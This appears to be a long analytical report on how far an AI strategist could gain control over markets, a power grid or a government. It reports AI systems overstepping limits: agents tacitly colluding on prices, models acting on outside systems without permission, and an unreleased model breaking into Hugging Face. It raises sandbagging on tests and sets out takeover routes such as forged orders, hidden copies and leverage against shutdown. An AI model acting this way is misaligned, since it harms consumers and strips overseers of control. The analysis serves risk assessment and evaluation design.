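A lie can move prices for much less money than trading can. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Selyukh reports in *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* that nearly all US markets plunged within three minutes. The Dow Jones index fell 0.98 percent, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion. By the square-root rule, a seller would need to trade about a full day's volume to push a market with 1 percent volatility down as far as the Dow fell.

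Prices recovered quickly. KQED puts the tweet at 1:07 p.m., and the Associated Press (2013) issued its denial at 1:12. The S&P 500 ended the day up 1.04 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Traders could have been suspicious even sooner, because the story never appeared on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013).

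Twelve years later, traders had evidently not become much more careful. On April 7, 2025, an X account with about 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Larger accounts repeated the claim, followed by CNBC and Reuters. According to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025), the S&P 500 rose more than 7 percent, then lost nearly all of the gain once the White House called the story fake. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) puts the swing at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. The earliest known post appeared at about 10:11, so the rumor may not explain all of the swing.

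Neither case required much skill at persuasion. The hackers had access to an account that traders trusted, and investors badly wanted to hear the tariff rumor. Both lies failed quickly because the White House could deny them. A lie that nobody can check quickly may last longer, and some lies can come true if enough people believe them. For example, if enough depositors believe a false rumor that a bank is failing, they can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

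### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

In most countries, it is illegal for competitors to agree to keep prices high, but pricing software may be able to keep them high without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early experiment in which programs set prices for two simulated firms. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how profitable each action is likely to be in the long run. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered what both firms had charged in the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs chose at random at first and gradually settled on whatever had worked best.

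Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and Δ averaged between 70 and 90 percent. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually went back up. When the researchers made the programs value the next round's profit at only 35 percent of the current round's, Δ fell to 16 percent. That is good evidence that the high prices depended on the prospect of punishment.

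Learning this took about 850,000 rounds on average at the middle settings. Firms that changed their prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half, and a competitor could take advantage of their experiments during that time. Firms could train the programs in a simulation first, but real rivals might behave differently.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of prices at two competing firms for 300 rounds. Each copy was instructed to maximize long-run profit, saw the recent prices and wrote plans for its next round. The instructions didn't suggest cooperating, and the copies could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. The version that warned against actions that undermine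 profitability produced profits close to those of a monopoly. The other version, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. An August 2026 update of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

To find out why, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation.

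Other experiments suggest that language models can collude on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models decided how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. Such arrangements can break down. In the vending machine contest, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Researchers have also begun working on ways to prevent collusion, for example in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

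Trading programs can learn something similar. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two Q-learning programs know what an asset is worth and most other traders don't. The programs earn more if both hold back, because trading aggressively on what they know moves the price close to the asset's true value and leaves them little profit. They learned to hold back without communicating, whether random trading by others was light or a thousand times heavier.

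The reasons were different in the two cases. With little random trading, the price showed when someone had traded aggressively, and both programs then traded aggressively for a time as punishment. With a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for that. A program that traded aggressively would sometimes lose heavily through bad luck, give the strategy a low rating and rarely try it again. Good luck didn't have the opposite effect, because a program kept using any strategy it had overrated, which corrected the rating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected less of the speculators' information, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

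Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. The objection to the word is fair, but other investors lose money whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement is also a legal problem that worries Dou and colleagues, because competition law mostly relies on evidence of communication or shared intent.

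All of these results come from small simulated markets, usually with two competitors. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and they cite 2026 research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. But firms that could already raise prices may have been more eager to buy the software.

The high prices in these experiments depended on both programs, so neither was steering the market alone. A company that supplied pricing software to most sellers in a market would have much more control. If a few harmless-looking phrases can raise prices, the supplier could raise them across the market without any seller noticing why. Regulators already watch for suppliers in this position. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, accusing it of helping competing landlords align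 their rents.

### Causing a crisis

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI models trading with more autonomy could learn that they make more money during market stress, and then act to make such stress more likely. They could do this by exploiting weaknesses in other firms' strategies. For example, funds that have borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall, so pushing prices down a little can set off much more selling.

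The Bank also worries that, even without such learning, many firms relying on the same few models or data sources may take similar positions and all try to sell at once.

The Bank of England thinks these possibilities are worth preparing for, but it has not seen them happen. In April 2025 it judged that autonomous AI trading models were not yet widely used. A year later, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding.

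Disrupting an economy is much easier than directing one. A saboteur needs only one of many things to go wrong and can ignore what happens afterwards, while someone who wants a particular result has to keep adjusting as other people react. In 2013, hackers used a false tweet to erase $136.5 billion in stock market value for a few minutes, but they couldn't have got a power station built that way.

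### Sterling in 1992

Private traders have occasionally defeated a government's economic plan, most famously in Britain in September 1992. Britain had joined the European exchange rate mechanism two years earlier and promised to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks, which set a floor of about 2.78 marks. Germany was keeping interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, so Britain had to keep its own rates high to support the pound, even though its economy was weak.

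In 1992, a fund run by the investor George Soros bet about $10 billion that the pound would fall. On September 16 the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds, while the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent. Traders kept selling, and that evening Britain suspended its membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. Soros's fund made about $1 billion. The Treasury later estimated that the episode cost the country £3.3 billion.

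The promise itself made the bet attractive. The pound was already close to its floor, so anyone betting against it had little to lose. A trader who stood to lose 1 percent if the promise held and gain 10 percent if it broke would profit on average as long as the chance of a break was above one in eleven.

Soros also didn't have to outspend the Bank of England alone, because banks, companies and other funds were selling pounds too. The Bank had committed to buying pounds at the floor. Many British homeowners had mortgages whose cost rose with interest rates, so traders doubted that the government would keep rates at 15 percent for long. Germany's central bank was unwilling to support the pound without limit.

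The same kind of bet can fail when a government has the means and the will to defend its promise. In August 1998, speculators were betting against Hong Kong's currency and its stock market. The authorities surprised them by buying about HK$118 billion of local shares, roughly US$15 billion, and the currency kept its link to the US dollar.

In the British case, ordinary human investors came close to meeting the test for out-planning a government. An AI that was unusually good at spotting promises a government couldn't keep might do this more often, though other traders would be looking for the same promises. But Soros gained only money, not power over what happened next. Britain's government cut interest rates and chose its own replacement policy, an inflation target.

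### Could one mind run an economy?

The best-known argument that nobody could direct a whole economy is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A planner would have to know which machines are idle, which workers have unusual skills and which ships are about to leave half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. Hayek thought some of it could never enter statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. He therefore argued that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

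Prices give people much of the information they need about the rest of the world. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and its users buy less of it, though hardly any of them need to know what happened. The adjustment then spreads to substitutes for tin and to everything made from it, without anyone giving an order.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, say that powerful AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn unwritten local know-how into data that other people can own and use, and it lets a central office process far more information. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as a choice between headquarters and local entrepreneurs. In the model, both changes move control toward headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom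 for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he takes Hayek's point about statistics to mean that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle the real nature of dispersed information. But he worries that AI companies will centralize information anyway.

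Cheap data and computation solve part of Hayek's problem. A shipping company can now track every container, and software can plan routes that no clerk could. But some knowledge doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice, such as how much a family would give up to keep its home warm in an unusually cold week. People also have reasons to hide what they know. A supplier won't volunteer the lowest price it would accept, and it may use its own AI to keep that price secret.

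Large firms are also weak evidence about whether anyone could plan an entire economy. A firm that centralizes its decisions can still compare its costs with outside prices, but the planner of an entire economy would have no outside prices to use. Hayek's argument therefore remains a good reason to doubt that an AI could run an economy centrally. It gives much less reason to doubt that an AI could achieve a narrow goal. The company that wants the grid can use market prices like everyone else and leave most decisions to the grid's existing managers.

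### Ownership, loans and lobbying

A company like that would do better to acquire rights than to manipulate prices. A large shareholder can help choose the board. A lender can attach conditions to a loan and refuse to renew it, which is a serious threat to a grid operator short of cash. An employer can threaten to close a factory in a marginal constituency, and a lobbyist can get a clause into a law that lasts for decades. None of this requires deception, and the influence doesn't disappear when people find out about it.

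A 5 percent stake in a grid operator worth $10 billion would cost $500 million, or 250 times what the forecasting AI had made on Kalshi. If 0.5 percent of the operator's shares change hands each day, the stake equals ten days' trading. Buying it would raise the price by about 6 percent under the square-root rule, assuming 2 percent volatility. A wealthy buyer could afford that but might not be able to keep the purchase secret. In the United States, investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares generally have to disclose it.

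Centralization could make this kind of influence easier to get. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about firms becoming larger and industries more concentrated, an actor would have fewer boards to win over. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Owners might even hand decisions to AI voluntarily because their competitors were doing so, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and then the actor wouldn't need a hostile purchase.

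Legal rights depend on courts and police to enforce them, so they last only as long as the government is willing to respect them. The energy ministry could block the purchase on national security grounds, limit what the grid charges or take the network into public ownership. To gain and keep control of the grid, an AI strategist would have to keep the ministry from doing any of these things. A fortune made in the markets would help only if the AI could turn it into political support.

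## How much physical access a superhuman strategist would need

Physical access is the ability to act on the material world, directly through machines or indirectly through people and firms. For example, if a government nationalizes a power grid run by a company's AI, it can send police to the control room, and the AI has no body to block the door. People often ask whether a superintelligence would need a body, but that question is too coarse because physical access comes in degrees, and a plan that is hopeless with a little of it may be easy with slightly more.

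### Five levels of access

| What the AI has | What a superior planner could do | What would still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside contact | Work out plans | Nobody reads them |
| Conversation only | Advise, persuade or mislead the people it talks to | It can't act without them or check what they tell it |
| Internet and money | Trade, rent servers, run copies of itself, order goods, write to anyone | It can't own a company or inspect a delivery |
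| The services of people and firms | Have almost anything built, moved or repaired that existing companies can handle | Its helpers work at human speed, and they can refuse or call the police |
| Its own factories and robots | Do physical work without anyone's consent | It still needs energy, materials and time, and armies can attack it |

The lowest level of access rarely lasts, because an AI is useless to its owner if nobody reads its output. Once an engineer acts on one of its answers, the AI has access through conversation, and how much it can do with that access depends on the listener. An AI that advises a trusting energy minister may affect the physical world more than one with a bank balance and no allies, since the minister can order a power line built. Nobody knows how far such a minister would follow bad advice.

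Money helps because an AI can pay builders to pour concrete without convincing them that the building is a good idea. The main obstacle is legal, since an AI can't hold shares or sign a lease in its own name and needs a person or company to do it. The AI in the grid example already has such a person or company, which puts it well ahead of the AI on a laptop.

### From a message to a building

An AI can turn information into physical action by hiring people, buying things, persuading people or giving orders through an institution. Suppose the grid company's AI sets out to build a backup control room. It emails a brief to an architect, pays a builder, orders equipment from a manufacturer and, if a planning officer hesitates, argues for the project. When the room is ready, technicians move the controls there because the chief engineer's office told them to, and none of these people has to know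 that software chose the site.

An AI that needs people to act for it would need the least persuasion if its requests reached them as orders. A technician follows an instruction because of who sent it, so an AI that drafts the chief engineer's emails can give instructions with the engineer's authority. Requiring technicians to phone the engineer before any unusual work would stop a forged order, but not one the engineer had approved without reading.

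The AI also has to rely on what people tell it. A builder can use cheap concrete and send photographs of another builder's work. The AI can hire an inspector, and a second one to check the first, but each inspector costs money and might ask questions. Human clients have the same problem, though they can visit the site themselves.

Consumers are already giving AI some of this access. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that their users connect (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). US subscribers can approve those purchases in a digital wallet, and the agents will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates for its users, according to Constantin's *Meta launches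 Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in Muse's first month and a half. They shopped so much that Meta had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026).

Each of these agents spends its own user's money, which is different from one strategist controlling them all. If a single AI controlled 10 million agents and diverted $50 through each, it would have $500 million, enough for the 5 percent stake in the grid operator. But 10 million people and their banks could notice.

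Some models have also acted on real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts.

### Chips, power and the off switch

An AI runs on chips in a particular building, and somebody has to supply that building with power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a government could exploit this dependence to stop a rival state's AI project. It could begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a model's training. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a late resort it could bomb the site. The paper is about states deterring one another, but an AI acting for itself would have the same weaknesses.

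Burying the data center is a poor defense. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and adding many more chips later would be prohibitively difficult. Few companies can make the chips that the best models need, so governments could also cut off replacements.

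An AI could try to hide by spreading out. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that steals money online (North Korea has stolen billions of dollars this way) and runs copies of itself in scattered data centers. But hiding would limit how many copies it could run. A few on rented servers might go unnoticed, while millions would need large data centers, which satellites can easily spot.

An AI can also become too useful to switch off, as the ministry's systems did in the example of gradual delegation. A government would hesitate to close a data center that also handled its hospital records and tax payments.

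Kelly said that experiments take time, and so does construction. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does a century's worth of thinking during a two-year building project, but the concrete still takes just as long to set.

### Influence and independence

The AI needs people to supply its chips and power. Cotra proposes watching for "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and machines that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines and data centers, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Today's systems are far from self-sufficient, and Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population.

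In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's reasons are mostly about hardware. Six years earlier he had seen sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. A humanoid robot is much harder to build, because human hands are extremely sensitive and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow isn't worth having. Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

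Cotra replies that software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Chip makers can't keep up with demand, so companies have good reason to train AI on what their technicians know. A smarter system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, a much more speculative technology.

Lee has the better argument about the last few tasks. A mine that is 99 percent automated still needs someone on site for the remaining 1 percent, as do thousands of other places. But this argument is about whether an AI could do without people, and an AI could have a great deal of power while still needing them. Governments depend on farmers for food and still govern them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while people still did key physical jobs.

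Those people might not need much expertise. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. But he believes tens of millions of people would have to put up with it, and he doubts they would. Cotra says the danger grows as the number of people needed falls. An AI that needed only a few hundred helpers might coerce them or find people who wanted it to win.

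In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring an industry's dependence on people by imagining that they all stop work. Today, output in every major industry would fall to zero. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines could first produce anything at all by themselves. At "parity", losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Cotra thinks that AI research is close to adequacy. The production of chips and power, which is the part that matters for survival, is much further behind.

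### RAND's study of extinction

The claim that AI could kill everyone depends on the AI being independent. In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI with that goal could achieve it. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

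The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear war supported the hypothesis, since the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases looked more dangerous, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, although the team thought a huge release of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

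The team concluded that the AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed.

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

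The findings are reassuring about extinction but not about losing control, because the team deliberately excluded any outcome that didn't kill everyone, even the collapse of society. An AI that wanted to run a country's energy policy would not need chemical plants or have to kill everyone.

It may also become easier for an AI to gain control of physical systems. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, so it might not have to build its own. The paper also argues that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists access to real-world systems, long-term planning and evading oversight among the things AI would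 have to get much better at.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides a way to measure how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources, because strong programs can beat good players after giving up some of their own pieces. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played at slow tournament speed against the program Leela, which started without one of its rooks. The players included two International Masters, the rank just below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

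In 2026, Leela took on a larger handicap, giving up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. The first strong player to beat it over a long series of blitz games would win $300. After 300 games at three minutes a side, Leela had scored over 86 percent, so the organizer gave the players an extra second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead. He won 20 to 14 after losing on his first day.

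An extra rook is worth far more to people who have time to think. Grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2,714, scored only about 25 percent in blitz against Leela playing without a rook. Leela's developers estimate that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even with the same advantage. By the Elo formula, the grandmasters should score roughly 86 percent in those games. This suggests that a ministry facing a superior planner should avoid making decisions in a hurry.

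Chess is an easier test than politics, however. Without its queen, Leela still has 15 of its 16 pieces and pawns, and it moves as often as its opponent. An AI with a thousand dollars has almost nothing compared with a state, which can make many moves at once and may be able to shut it down. Leela is also a specialist. Its handicap versions have played more than a million games online, and their developers keep adjusting them. Lichess, which hosts the games, explains that Leela exploits human habits and accepts objectively worse positions to avoid trading pieces. An opponent who recognizes this can exploit it in turn. An AI political strategist would have had far less practice, and its opponents could share what they learned about it.

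### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some conquerors have won from much worse positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, discusses three in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, within about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

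Kokotajlo argues that better weapons can't fully explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of this kind of conquest and their opponents didn't. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. An AI might therefore need only a similar advantage over its opponents, without any miraculous technology. It could begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as the real ruler, with loyal people putting down any revolt.

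Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even after losing 90 percent of its strength, an empire would have been far stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. The second answer is weak because an army that loses 90 percent of its soldiers also loses most of its officers and much of its ability to act together, so its strength falls by more than 90 percent. The example of Afonso is a better reply, but he had more support from home and mostly took ports, which are much easier to hold from the sea than an inland empire.

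The invaders also had many local allies. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with tens of thousands of them, mostly enemies or resentful subjects of the Aztecs. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within both empires among historians' explanations for the conquests, along with Spanish boldness, firepower and horses. Kokotajlo can fairly count the alliances as evidence of diplomatic skill, but the grievances existed before Cortés arrived, and the same skill would have achieved less against a united opponent.

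The technological gap may also have been wider than Kokotajlo allows. Steel armor and cavalry were new to the Aztecs and Incas, who needed time to learn how to fight them, and later Inca forces did better in open battle. Japan's navy was far weaker than Western navies in the 1850s, but Japan had time to adopt their technology and kept its independence. Kokotajlo's cases are all successes, so they can't show how often a small force with a modest edge fails.

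The biggest difference between the conquerors and an AI without a body is that the conquerors could use physical force themselves. Pizarro's men could seize an emperor. The conquests are therefore evidence that skill can multiply a small amount of force, but poor evidence that skill can succeed without any. The conquerors' local allies are a more useful precedent, because they did much of the fighting for their own reasons. An AI with access only to conversation and money would have to find similar allies.

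### What an AI could do without robots

An AI working through a company could take over the electricity grid without robots, using email, telephone and bank transfers as human executives do. Its lack of a body is therefore a poor reason to dismiss warnings about political or economic influence. An AI would need even less physical access in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people gradually hand over control, because the institutions involved give it access themselves.

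Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a machine with few resources needn't stay weak also holds, but in a more limited form. The machine could recruit people, but it could grow only as fast as they worked and only as long as they cooperated. Neither the chess games nor the conquests show that it could do this from almost nothing against a government that knew about it.

The final phase of Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI may kill the people able to oppose it, needs much more physical access. If the AI also killed the people who ran its power stations, it would soon shut down, unless it already had machines to do their work. It could avoid that problem by keeping those workers alive and obedient, which would still be a disaster for them.

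Until AI can supply its own chips and power, a government can close the data centers an AI strategist depends on if it finds them and is willing to accept the losses. The strategist therefore has to keep the government from finding them or from agreeing to close them. This might not take superhuman skill if ministries are divided and the economy relies on the same data centers.

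## How strategic capability could be measured as a whole

No existing test shows whether an AI could keep a government from closing the data centers it runs on. Researchers have tested forecasting, persuasion, long tasks and trading separately, often with different models, and nobody has a sound way to combine the results. The most convincing measure would be a contest in which an AI pursues a goal while capable people try to stop it. Researchers could design one, but it would be expensive, and a model could lose on purpose.

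### Why separate scores don't add up

Suppose a plan needs all five parts of strategic capability (foreseeing, planning, winning cooperation, gaining resources and executing), and that each part succeeds or fails independently. System A succeeds at four of them 90 percent of the time and at the fifth 30 percent of the time. System B succeeds at each 75 percent of the time. System A has the higher average, 78 percent against 75, but it completes only about 20 percent of its plans, while system B completes about 24 percent. Raising A's weak part by ten percentage points would increase its completion rate to about 26 percent, compared with about 22 percent if one of its strong parts improved by the same amount.

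In that example, the weakest part sets the limit. A rich company's AI might pay to get around the weakness, while an AI on a laptop with the same five scores could not. The parts also interfere with one another, since lies that win people over today can lose the system their cooperation later. Forecasting contests supply the questions, and Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench leaves out the work of formulating the right ones. The grid company's AI would have to work out for itself that the outcome depends on whether a particular bank renews a loan.

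Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the general problem in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as one of "construct validity", or whether a test measures what its designers intend. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying memorized information, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing matters more but is much harder to score, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure way to learn how useful an AI product is in practice is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic scenarios. For strategy, that would mean testing an AI against experienced officials, lawyers and lobbyists.

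### What a test has to fix

A month-long exercise could be based on the fight over the electricity grid. One side plays the foreign company, and people who have worked in ministries, regulators, banks and unions play those roles. The company wins if it controls the grid at the end.

The organizers should compare the AI with the best human team they can recruit, playing the company against equally good opponents, because almost any AI would look superhuman next to a team of students. They should probably run the exercise once without letting the people use AI, to see how the machine compares with unaided people, and once with AI allowed, which is closer to what a real ministry would do. They should specify which model the people can use, since a ministry using last year's system might do much worse than one using the same system as its opponent.

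A test should count computing power among each side's starting resources, along with money, staff, contacts, inside information and legal rights. If an AI beats a team with a $50,000 budget while running up a $1 million computing bill, it may have won only because it spent more. A deadline limits both how long events have to unfold and how long each side can think. Running the exercise at two speeds would show how much of an AI's lead comes from thinking faster.

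The opponents must be free to adapt. The ministry's players should be able to refuse meetings, rewrite the ownership rules and tell the next group of players what they have learned about the AI's behavior. Otherwise, the exercise would measure how well an AI exploits opponents who can't respond to its tactics.

The organizers also need an outcome they can check. Judges can establish who holds most of the shares and who runs the control room, but they would struggle to agree on who had gained "influence". The judges should be people, since a language model may reward a plan for being well written. Continuing the game for a while after an apparent win would help show whether the ministry can reverse it.

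### Finding the handicap

Varying the starting budget would show how far skill can make up for a bad position, which a win rate with equal budgets doesn't show. Suppose human teams playing the company win half the time when they start with $10 million, and an AI wins half the time when it starts with $2 million. The AI then does as well as the people with a fifth of the money, a handicap of five to one.

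Leela's developers do something similar when they take away its queen. The persuasion researchers came close to this design when they slowed the AI until it tied with coached debaters, but they didn't vary the AI's resources.

Organizers could look for the break-even budget with a staircase procedure like the ones used in hearing tests. They would cut the AI's next budget after each win and raise it after each loss. The budget would hover around the level at which the AI wins half the time, so few contests would use budgets that make the result obvious.

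The size of the handicap depends on two things. Let s be the factor by which the AI improves the odds of winning compared with a human team on the same budget, and let d be the factor by which doubling the budget improves the odds. If both factors stay the same at every budget, the handicap is

h = 2^(ln s / ln d).

If an AI wins 75 percent of the time where human teams win 50 percent, its odds are three to one and theirs are even, so s is 3. If doubling the budget multiplies the odds by 1.5, the AI can give a handicap of about 6.5 to one. If doubling the budget multiplies the odds by 4, the handicap shrinks to about 1.7 to one. The AI's advantage in skill is the same in both cases, but it offsets a smaller budget gap when money matters more. The handicap measures the exchange rate between skill and resources. The two people arguing about the agent on the laptop disagreed about this exchange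 rate and had no way to measure it.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much skill an AI would need in a very bad position. To break even with a human team with a million times its budget, an AI would have to improve the odds about 3,200-fold if d is 1.5, and a trillion-fold if d is 4. I would not take either number literally, because the two factors surely change over such a range.

An AI with no money can't pay a filing fee, and even a rich government can spend only a limited amount on one dispute. The organizers would have to vary each resource separately, because an AI might manage with a fifth of the money but not with a fifth of the contacts.

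### How many contests it would take

Luck decides many contests, so a few wins prove little. To tell a true win rate p from an even contest, an experiment needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent contests. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, at which an even contest would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets 80 percent power, which means that the experiment would detect a real advantage of that size four times in five.

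| True win rate | Contests needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 90% | 10 |

Politics rarely produces 194 comparable contests. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections since 1788, under changing rules and with different issues each time. Researchers can repeat exercises, but 194 month-long exercises with 20 players each would take more than 300 person-years.

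Even that number assumes the contests are independent. If the organizers run each scenario ten times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, they need 2.8 times as many contests, or about 540. They also need more if they don't already know how often human teams win. Telling a 60 percent win rate from a 50 percent one then takes about 388 contests for the AI and 388 for the human teams.

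Detecting a large advantage takes far fewer contests than detecting a small one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win almost every time, and about ten contests in the exercise could reveal an advantage of that size. A 55 percent win rate could easily go unnoticed, although it would be valuable to a company that used the AI in hundreds of real disputes.

Computer simulations can easily run thousands of contests, but their simulated officials may not behave like real ones. Replaying historical crises has a different flaw, because a model's training data may include how they ended. An AI that appears to predict Britain's defeat by currency traders in 1992, for example, may only be recalling it. The hospital sepsis tool that failed in use had a similar problem. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed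 antibiotics for sepsis, which made it look far better in testing than it was.

### Bringing out a model's best

A human team would prepare for the exercise for weeks. An AI needs comparable help, such as good instructions, suitable tools, a memory that lasts the month, practice games and enough computing power to run several copies. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance, and even large companies have neglected it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from its first year of formal safety testing, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

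A developer that underestimates a model may not monitor it closely enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

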